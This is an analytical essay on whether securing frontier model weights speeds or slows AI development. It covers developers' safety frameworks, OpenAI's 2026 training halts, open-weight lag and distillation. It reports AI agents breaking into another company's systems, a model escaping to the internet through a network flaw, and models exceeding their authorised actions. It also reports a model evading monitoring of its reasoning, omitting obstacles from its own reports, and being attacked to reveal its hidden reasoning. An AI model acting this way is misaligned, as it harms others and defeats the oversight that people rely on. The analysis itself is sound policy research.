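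Two other findings about East German espionage make the theft of weights look more serious. A few high-quality items produced most of East Germany's gains, and a frontier model's weights are very high-quality because they contain the result of an entire training run. The gains were also larger in sectors closer to West Germany's technological frontier, so a rival developer that is nearly caught up may learn more from a theft than one far behind. A stolen model might also displace less of the thief's own research than a stolen chip design did, because a model that writes code can help with that research.

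The loss of follow-on invention is much less relevant to weights. Gross studied inventions that patents would otherwise have made public, whereas the weights in question are already private, so better security takes nothing away from outside researchers. They would lose access if a security rule stopped a developer from publishing weights it would otherwise have released.

Better security could also do harm if it made labs more secretive about their methods. Ganglmair and Reimers found that patenting fell most for processes that customers can't see, and training methods are such processes. A lab gives up little by publishing a method it expects to leak anyway, so it has more reason to stay silent if it trusts its security. This would slow other developers and might make them repeat work that the lab had already done. Protecting only the weights should have much less of this effect. For work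 inside the lab, the government contractors are a more hopeful comparison, since they shared secrets with selected people and showed no measurable loss of follow-on work.

Png's study is a better guide than Gross's to how weight security would affect the owner's incentive to invest. A secrecy order could stop a firm from selling its invention, which helps explain why firms left the affected fields. Weight security, like trade-secret law, protects the owner and leaves it free to sell. Leading AI developers also resemble the large, high-tech companies that increased their R&D in Png's data. His 3% is still only a reasonable first guess at how much a commercial developer might respond. Trade-secret law deters employees and competitors whom a court can punish, but it hardly deters a foreign intelligence agency. The slowdown from security could also easily cancel out an increase of that size,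 since encryption alone lengthened training by at least 11% in Asad and Grunseid's tests.

The 40% fall in R&D that Kao and Tadepalli report suggests that security could also speed up the leader by protecting the money it spends on research. This would matter if a theft would otherwise cost the leader much of its revenue. But the revenue losses from theft were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on R&D, where an established technology stays valuable for a long time. AI developers spend heavily on research and replace their models often, so a theft would probably cost them a smaller share of their revenue.

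None of these studies is a good guide to how much a government would invest. The companies Png studied were trying to make a profit. In the 1970s, East Germany decided to become a world leader in computing and directed large resources to microchips. It relied more on spying as the West tightened its trade embargo. A state that can't steal American models might similarly pay to develop its own, even if no private investor would. East Germany's experience suggests domestic research would replace only part of what the state lost, but a larger country with a strong AI industry could probably replace more.

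## Whether better security leads developers to train and release more

A developer's own rules can also make security a reason to build, because a company that has promised to wait for adequate defences can proceed once it has them. Some critics also expect executives to approve larger training runs because they trust their defences, even if no written rule required those defences.

OpenAI's conduct provides some evidence. In 2026, it twice stopped some or all of the training of its most capable models because it judged its safeguards inadequate. Both times, it later resumed training and released a stronger model.

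### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a security condition with two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three capabilities. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat.

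| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice real help in creating a known threat | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or completes the whole process without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
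| AI self-improvement | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Fully automates AI research |

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have security controls in place during development and sufficient safeguards before release. The controls include layered defences, access only for staff who need it, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Unlike RAND's levels, OpenAI's list doesn't specify which attackers the controls should stop, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI has met the condition.

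A model at Critical needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards and the security controls.

Of these conditions, the one for High self-improvement depends most on security, so if better security allows faster progress anywhere, it should do so here. Security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for this level, although another part of the framework calls for a report on the risk of misaligned behaviour from any model at High. A lab with good security could therefore meet most of the requirements for using a model that speeds up AI research.

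The company also decides for itself whether it has met its conditions. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a deputy makes the decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, so the requirements are weakest when competition is most intense. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

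Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model needed this protection, but could no longer rule out that the model would seriously help someone with basic scientific training make a weapon of mass destruction. The security was ready in time, so the release doesn't show how long Anthropic would have waited for it. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Finishing security work does less to permit further training or releases when a company hasn't promised to wait for it.

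The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability, with higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. These levels are only recommendations, so they are easier to set aside than a promise to stop.

### OpenAI's August halt and the release of Astra

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon let them run code again, with tighter limits, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

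On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. It paused all Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access, closer monitoring, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights.

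The fullest account of the slowdown is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued. A significant number of Astra projects also had to wait until engineers moved them to the new environments.

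OpenAI wrote that this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave safety and alignment projects priority in the move and chose to make other research wait longer. This is one case relevant to the worry that strict security slows safety research most.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described the rule as strict. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said people could not proceed with their workloads until the requirements were met.

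OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, but still held back some smaller experiments. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The rollout began two days later, 27 days after the first announcement that Critical was possible.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its framework as written. The framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new requirements, but continued other Astra work while still developing those requirements. It had not yet formally rated Astra as Critical, and by the time it did, it also considered the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical, but it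 was still rewriting it in mid-August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

During the same summer, Anthropic paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks and moved about 150 engineers to security. On 31 August, it called on the industry to coordinate on both safety and the pace of development, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. How much moving the engineers slowed Anthropic's progress depends on what they would otherwise have built, which isn't public.

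### Protection against thieves and containment of models

Most of the summer's security work was meant to stop OpenAI's own models from reaching systems they had no permission to use, not to prevent theft. *Path to Astra* describes two dangers from a model with Astra's cyber skills: malicious people could use it, or the model could take harmful actions nobody requested. Theft adds to the first danger, because a thief can remove the safeguards, but the summer's pauses were a response to the second.

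| OpenAI's measure | Use against thieves | Use against its own models |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger weight protection and encryption | Main purpose | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| Fewer shared services and standing permissions | Limits what an intruder can reach | Limits what a model can reach |
| Isolated environments for code that models write | Some, if an intruder has tampered with the code | Main purpose |
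| Separating risky work from the internet | Closes some routes out for stolen data | Main purpose |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning and actions | Some, if an intruder is directing a model | Main purpose |
| Training models to respect restrictions | Almost none once someone has the weights | Main purpose |

Weight security overlaps with protection against misbehaving models because it also covers copying by AI systems. An isolated network can prevent a person from taking the weights out and a model from getting onto the internet. But monitoring and better-behaved models would have been necessary even if nobody had ever tried to steal from OpenAI.

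This distinction limits what the pauses can show about weight security. A developer has an immediate reason to stop training if a model may attack other companies during the run. Theft of the weights might never happen, or might happen months later without anyone noticing, so OpenAI's willingness to stop over possible attacks doesn't establish that it would stop over the risk of theft. The 7 August requirements did include protection for the weights, but OpenAI didn't say how much of the delay this caused.

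The case for releasing Astra also rested largely on its behaviour. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

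OpenAI further reduced the risk by initially limiting Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). So the safeguards let OpenAI release a stronger model, but even perfect protection of the weights would not have met its conditions alone.

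### The September halt and GPT-6.2 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. The reported measures are again mostly for containment. Training environments for frontier models no longer have live internet access, and a new control system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

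OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promised better results on demanding tasks from fewer tokens, and therefore at lower cost.

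GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, where the main requirement is security controls. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits OpenAI with also adding extra monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts these would be enough when they mattered most.

Some of the results he quotes were worse than before. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning, and it more often failed to mention known obstacles when it reported on its work. Most of its other alignment results were about the same. OpenAI released it anyway, so the company's conditions evidently did not require every safety result to be at least as good as before.

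OpenAI has come closest to admitting the confidence effect. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company's stricter requirements slow releases but make it more confident about moving forward safely. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had already said when GPT-6 Astra came out that OpenAI must be willing to withhold further scaling when it isn't confident enough in safety. If OpenAI does hold back scaling for this reason, gaining confidence would allow it to continue.

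Neither statement shows that the security work made OpenAI build faster. We would need to know what OpenAI would have done without that work to tell.

### Whether the developer would have waited

The size of the permission effect depends on how long a developer would wait for adequate security. Let r be the month in which it has the chips, data and methods for a training run, s the month in which its security meets the condition, and w the month in which it would waive or rewrite the condition if its security still fell short. Training then starts in month max(r, min(s, w)), the first month in which the developer has what it needs for the run and has either met the condition or stopped waiting to meet it.

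In the following illustration, extra security work brings s forward from month 9 to month 3.

| Developer | Start without the extra work | Start with it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now, never waives the condition | Month 9 | Month 3 | 6 months |
| Ready now, would wait at most 4 months | Month 4 | Month 3 | 1 month |
| Ready now, would wait at most 1 month | Month 1 | Month 1 | None |
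| Gets its chips in month 8, never waives the condition | Month 9 | Month 8 | 1 month |
| Ready now, has no condition | Now | Now | None |

Security work makes a large difference only in the first row, where security is the last obstacle and the developer would wait for it. If the developer would soon have gone ahead anyway, or is also waiting for chips, the work saves little or no time. The table also leaves out the resources the work uses, such as engineers taken from other projects. Including them could turn a small gain into a loss.

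Whether security work speeds up the developer in the first row also depends on the comparison. The developer starts six months earlier than if it had left its security unfinished, but three months later than if it had never made the promise. Critics who blame the security work for speeding up this developer have to assume it would have made the promise anyway. Someone deciding whether to support both the promise and the security needed to keep it should expect the combination to slow the developer down.

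The events of 2026 suggest that OpenAI's conditions did constrain its work for a few weeks at a time. It held back a large training run it wanted to do and reviewed other work piece by piece. The Indian Express reports, citing one unnamed source, that a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August. OpenAI would have had less reason to move so many people if it had meant to resume training whether or not it met its conditions. But it was also facing questions from local, state and federal officials, and it may just have wanted to prevent another break-in.

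How much longer OpenAI would have waited is unknown. The runs resumed within weeks, so the company never had to decide whether to keep to its rules through a delay of six months or a year, which would have let rivals get well ahead. Protection against the most capable states (SL5) could take that long, since Thiergart's group aimed only to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. A promise to wait for SL5 would therefore be much harder for a developer to keep than anything required in 2026.

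The July break-in led to both OpenAI's pause and its security work, so the fact that training resumed after the work was finished is weak evidence that the work caused more training. Without the break-in, OpenAI might have kept its old safeguards and never paused. Some of its new rules covered activity it had previously considered less risky. For instance, before the break-in it didn't monitor every training run in which a model used tools.

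Security could more clearly speed up a developer by preventing interruptions. If hardening a lab's systems takes four weeks and each security failure stops training for 11 days, as one did in September, the work saves time overall once it has prevented three failures. OpenAI's August work did not prevent the September failure, but it may have prevented others. A developer could gain time this way even without a formal condition, but only if it stops training when security fails.

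### The warnings from OpenAI's staff

The strongest evidence that better security doesn't lead developers to train and release much more is that OpenAI kept building in years when it had less security. In November 2026, the Indian Express published a Reuters report on internal warnings that began before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said employees had taken security concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some of these employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

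Their complaints were mostly about theft, and more about algorithmic secrets than weights. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on widely used services for sharing code and messages. In 2023, Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about the danger of Chinese infiltration. He shared it with some board members after an outsider obtained details of GPT-4.

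Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, made the broadest claim. He wrote publicly that leaders across the AI industry face such intense competition that they "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even to protect themselves from America's greatest adversaries.

OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said its recent actions showed that its security programme was working. The company now reviews its internal tools regularly. OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. On 2 November, after Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another round of intensive work on its defences.

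The former employees' account is partly anonymous, and people who warned about security may remember the warnings that failed better than those that worked. But if the account is broadly right, weak protection against theft did not stop OpenAI from training and releasing GPT-4 and its successors. Better protection in those years would then have led OpenAI to train and release little more than it did, and would mainly have slowed it down. That would put OpenAI in or near the last row of the illustration.

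DePue's claim therefore weakens the case that security speeds up AI, even though he meant it as a criticism of the labs. If leaders won't wait for better security, achieving it doesn't let them start sooner. The August and September halts are evidence that leaders have become more willing to wait, at least for models that might attack other people's systems. If they also become willing to wait for protection against theft, the conditions will delay training more often, and security work will have a larger effect on when training starts.

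### Stronger models as the means of defence

Security might also encourage more training because a company that relies on its best model for protection has a reason to want a better one. OpenAI expects AI models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models, and considers it crucial that its safeguards can improve along with the models. The November work on its defences uses OpenAI's own models to look for weaknesses.

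The security of others can also be a reason to release a model sooner. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and it plans to widen access to Astra for this purpose. Withholding the model would leave those defenders with weaker tools.

This effect is easy to exaggerate. OpenAI already has strong commercial reasons to train and sell better models, and most protections for weights, such as two-person approval or a cap on outgoing data, don't need a frontier model. The argument that a company needs its next model to make the current one safe could matter more in a close decision, such as whether to resume a halted run, and outsiders would find it hard to check.

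### Government bargains

Governments can also attach security requirements to benefits they offer developers. An executive order by President Biden in January 2025 offered leases on federal land and faster permits for large AI data centres. In return, developers had to pay for construction, supply enough clean power to match their sites' use, and meet security requirements.

President Trump revoked that order in July 2025 and replaced it with another that speeds up permits for data centres. A project can qualify by its size, for example with an investment of at least $500 million or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. Developers could therefore get faster permits without accepting the earlier order's security conditions, so it is hard to attribute any extra building since then to security.

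Chip exports are a better example of a condition that might constrain companies, because a foreign buyer can't legally get the most advanced American chips without approval. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have let approved cloud companies send chips to many countries without a licence for each shipment. The companies would have had to meet security standards and keep at least three quarters of their AI computing power in the United States and allied countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, before companies had to comply. In November 2025, it approved sales of tens of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, subject to security and reporting requirements.

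If those governments would not have received the chips otherwise, agreeing to security requirements increased their computing power, but not necessarily the world's total. While chips are scarce, a sale to the Gulf may leave fewer for American buyers, so the bargain may mostly change where AI development happens. The world's total would rise only if the extra orders led manufacturers to produce more chips, or if the buyers had land and electricity that American data centres lacked.

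## How fast capabilities spread while weights stay closed, and who stays ahead

Securing weights probably delays most of those behind the leader by months at present. The length of this delay matters for judging how weight security affects the pace of AI. It depends on how often weights are stolen and how soon others reach the same capability without them. The estimate is based on a few leaks, several measurements of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and reports from developers and governments about attempts to copy models.

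### Known leaks, and the shortage of known thefts

The two best-known leaks of model weights apparently began with people who had permission to use them. In February 2023, Meta started giving the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted them online, and hobbyists were soon running the smaller versions on laptops. In January 2024, a compressed copy of an older model by Mistral, a French developer, appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2, a later Meta model with published weights.

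Neither leak advanced the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than LLaMA, less than two weeks after LLaMA leaked. The LLaMA leak did let many outsiders learn how to run and adapt language models cheaply, but Meta published Llama 2 that July under a license that let most companies use it. Better security at Meta would therefore have delayed that learning by perhaps four or five months, unless the leak helped persuade Meta to publish Llama 2.

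OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, but few cases are known of anyone stealing weights, according to Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters report. The article covers letters that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, sent to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) at the end of September 2026. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a single theft could wipe out America's lead.

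That Khanna had to ask suggests outsiders know little. A company may not notice that someone has copied its weights, and if it does, it has commercial reasons to keep quiet. A spy agency with a stolen model would want to use it secretly. The shortage of known thefts is therefore only weak evidence that thefts are rare. It is better evidence that nobody has been openly selling a stolen frontier model, because the victim would probably recognise it.

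### How far open-weight models trail

People who can't steal a model can wait until somebody publishes one that is as good. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates this wait using an index that combines a model's results on many tests. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points. These estimates are too close to show that the lag is growing.

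The lag seems longer for hacking, the capability that has worried developers most in 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on a version of the index for cyber skills and scored where the closed frontier had stood six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Epoch also found a longer lag outside cyber skills, of about seven months, on a test of whether models can follow furniture assembly from photographs.

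*How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, June 2026) calculates an open-weight model's lag as the time between the release of the first closed model to score at least as well and the open-weight model's own release. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, scored 51 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model by then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months therefore measure only how long one level of capability stayed exclusive to closed developers, and open-weight models could take much longer to reach 60. A model's lag is also shortest on the day it is released, because the model stays the same while closed developers continue to make progress.

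Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch's estimate of four months, the real lag would be nearly eight months. But the correction may be too large, because private testers often rely on outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting can make a model perform worse than it should.

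The lag has also varied over time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* describes one machine-learning test on which it took more than a year for an open-weight model, the largest version of Llama 3, to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek's R1, the first really capable open-weight model trained to reason at length, came out only four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model.

Someone who steals a new model only to use it gains roughly four months over someone who waits for a free equivalent, or six to seven months if the purpose is hacking. Weight security therefore can't keep a capability from criminals for long while other developers keep publishing comparable models. It can still give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools.

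### Copying a model through its answers

The lag may be short partly because followers use distillation, training a weaker model on the answers of a leader's model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many developers use distillation legitimately. Black Forest Labs made smaller versions of its own image generator this way, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. Distilling a model without its owner's permission is usually called adversarial distillation.

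Someone who distils a model needs more resources than someone who steals its weights. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from an industry body, the distilled model's capabilities depend partly on how many of the original model's answers the copier collects and how much computing power it has for training. Distillation therefore suits a company with its own chips and engineers, while a small group that just wants a powerful model would find the weights far more useful.

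Companies have done this on a large scale. In early 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had found over 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (summarised in Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). It attributed them to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, with MiniMax responsible for more than 13 million. The copiers wanted Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and working through long tasks. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like ordinary busy customers.

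In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said six companies, including Alibaba, Z.ai and the three Anthropic had named, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and said it had significantly shortened their development times and cut their training costs. They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data. They advised American developers to watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn, and subtly alter answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful.

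In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. It added that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

These accusations call for some caution. The agencies' summary doesn't estimate how much time distillation saved. The agencies also say DeepSeek copied GPT-5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, long after R1 came out. Perhaps they meant later versions of R1 and V3. Moonshot has denied that it made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Outside researchers asked several open-weight models 90 questions and found that on some questions, Kimi K3's reasoning was strikingly similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and an American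 one showed no such similarity to Claude. But the researchers acknowledged that their findings "cannot causally establish distillation", according to The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted*.

Even if the accusations are right, distillation probably doesn't let a follower take the lead. Dario Amodei, writing for Anthropic in July 2026, argued that distillation cannot give China capabilities that match or exceed America's, but can bring China's best models to within a few months of them. He says it takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly makes up for the chips that Chinese companies can't get because of export controls. Anthropic has an interest in this view because it sells the models being distilled, but its estimate is consistent with the measured lag.

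### Whether developers can stop distillation

Distillers particularly want a model's hidden reasoning, the working it produces before it answers. Developers usually show users only a summary of it. In the summer of 2026, the researchers who examined Kimi K3 also found a way to recover hidden reasoning from models by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies then blocked this method. OpenAI had meanwhile noticed a campaign to recover hidden reasoning, led by people linked to Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July with 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users, and that OpenAI had shut it down by 28 July. OpenAI said the attempts were not necessarily successful.

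The defences have improved a great deal since then, at least in OpenAI's own tests. In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described automated attacks that adapted to the model's responses and tried to recover its reasoning about an earlier question. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the success rate of attacks on the reasoning behind the current answer fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that OpenAI used six models as attackers.

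If the 0.2% rate held for each of a million separate attempts, 2,000 would still succeed, compared with 540,000 at the old rate. Real attackers may also find methods that OpenAI didn't test. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports that security researchers found another gap in OpenAI's protections after the August repairs. OpenAI closed it on 23 October.

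OpenAI also tested how much seeing a model's hidden reasoning helps someone copy it. It trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first stage of training, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After a later stage of reinforcement learning, it did better only when both students could use the most computing power OpenAI tested. With less computing power, the other student did better.

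OpenAI concluded that protecting hidden reasoning may limit the spread of hacking skills. The results seem to support a modest version of this claim, since a copier can still learn a lot from the ordinary answers that OpenAI has to show its customers. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% therefore overstates how much harder distillation has become. Developers are still struggling to keep copiers off their services. ANI's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week, and that such activity increased significantly over the summer.

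Weight security does nothing to stop others from copying a model by training on its answers. A developer could prevent this by letting only its own staff use its best model.

### Methods that leave with people

Algorithmic secrets can spread even if a developer sells no access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors for them. The experts they consulted rated it highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs, to recruit or deceive people and to exploit weaknesses in staffing and procedures. Employees may also give a method away by accident, in casual conversation or a conference talk.

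In April 2026, Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). They accused China of using state-backed programmes, infiltration of companies and coercion to obtain AI technology, and asked the companies how they guard against this.

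The rate at which algorithms improve gives a rough idea of how much leaked methods help a rival. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as it did between 2012 and 2023, a rival whose methods are four months out of date needs 2^(4/8), or about 1.4, times as much computing power as the leader, so catching up would help it as much as having 40% more chips. A rival a year behind needs about 2.8 times as much computing power as the leader.

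Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab that protects its methods at the highest levels to restrict its researchers' travel and communication and to need government help. A commercial lab in close competition is unlikely to accept all of this, so methods will probably keep leaking steadily even as labs secure their weights.

### An illustration of the delay

How much better security delays a rival depends on how long the rival would take to catch up without stealing the weights. Suppose a rival is four months behind and would catch up at once if it stole the leader's weights. If it has a 50% chance of stealing them, its expected wait is 0.5 × 4 = 2 months. If better security cuts that chance to 10%, the expected wait rises to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 months, an average delay of 1.6 months. In general, the expected delay is (p₀ − p₁) × L, where p₀ and p₁ are the chances of theft before and after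 the improvement, and L is the wait without theft.

These quantities differ a lot between thieves. The numbers in this table are invented, but their order is plausible:

| Possible thief | Chance of theft before | Chance after | Wait without theft | Expected delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with its own AI developers | 90% | 60% | 4 months | 1.2 months |
| Company close behind the leader | 10% | 2% | 2 months | 0.2 months |
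| Small group, if others keep publishing weights | 30% | 1% | 7 months | 2 months |
| Small group, if nobody publishes a comparable model for five years | 30% | 1% | 60 months | 17 months |

Even expensive security improvements may not much reduce a leading state's chance of stealing the weights, and its own developers would soon reach the same level anyway. A company is easier to deter because it can't openly sell a stolen model without risking a lawsuit, and it can distil the leader's model instead. It therefore loses little when theft becomes harder.

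A small group can't train a frontier model, so it has to steal one or wait for someone to publish one. Fairly ordinary security may be enough to prevent the theft. The wait then depends on how soon other developers publish an equivalent model. The same security delays the group by two months in one row of the table and by almost a year and a half in the other. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous capability away from small groups would therefore have to secure the leaders' weights and also prevent followers from publishing equivalent ones, since either measure alone would achieve much less.

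The simple formula leaves out three effects. A stolen model may take time to set up, which makes theft less valuable and shortens the delay that security causes. If the thief would also use the model to speed up its own research, preventing the theft delays the thief by more than the formula suggests. A rival that can't steal also has more incentive to race, so it may try harder. In the first example, security would still delay the rival unless extra effort cut its four-month lag to less than about 2.2 months, because 0.9 × 2.2 is about 2.

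Security that fails against the strongest states can still do some good. Those states' intelligence agencies don't want terrorists to have powerful AI either, so an agency that steals a model has reason to guard its copy, though it might share it with allies. The number of groups that could steal a model therefore matters, as well as whether any of them can succeed. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of stealing a model, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65%. If security left only two of them able to try, that chance would fall to 19%.

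### Who benefits from slower diffusion

Critics worry that keeping capabilities from spreading entrenches the leading developers and whichever governments control them. If a handful of companies had AI far better than anyone else's, they could dominate other industries. A government that commandeered their models could gain a lasting advantage over rivals or over its own citizens.

Theft would do little to prevent entrenchment. Intelligence agencies and criminal syndicates are best able to steal weights, so a theft would usually pass the capability to another powerful organisation rather than to the public. Publishing weights spreads power much more widely. The concern about entrenchment therefore applies mostly to decisions not to publish and to security rules that make publishing harder, and less to better protection for weights that a developer would have kept private anyway.

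The measured lag also limits how entrenched the leaders can become. As long as anyone can download a model about as good as the best closed one of four months ago, the leaders can't charge much more for older capabilities. The same lag limits how much weight security can slow the spread of dangerous capabilities. If the lag grew to several years, secure weights would contain dangerous capabilities for longer, but concentration of power would be a much more serious problem.

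The lag could grow if the developers who now publish their best models, many of them Chinese, stopped doing so. The House Homeland Security Committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance. It also describes publication as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and says that the strategy's money-making stage has begun. If so, free models near the frontier may not remain available.

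Strict security could reduce outside scrutiny too. Researchers can examine a published model's internal workings, retrain it and repeat each other's experiments. They can study a closed model only through the interface its developer provides, unless the developer grants them further access. That access is harder to arrange when the model is on an isolated network with few authorised staff. But a lab could clear outside testers to work within its secure area, which would allow some independent checking while protecting the weights.

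Security also takes a larger share of a smaller developer's revenue. Much of the spending, including that on secure rooms, specialist staff and round-the-clock monitoring, depends little on how much the company sells. A programme that cost $100 million a year, for example, would take 1% of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 20% at one that earned $500 million. A rule that required the same protection from both could drive the smaller one out of frontier development.

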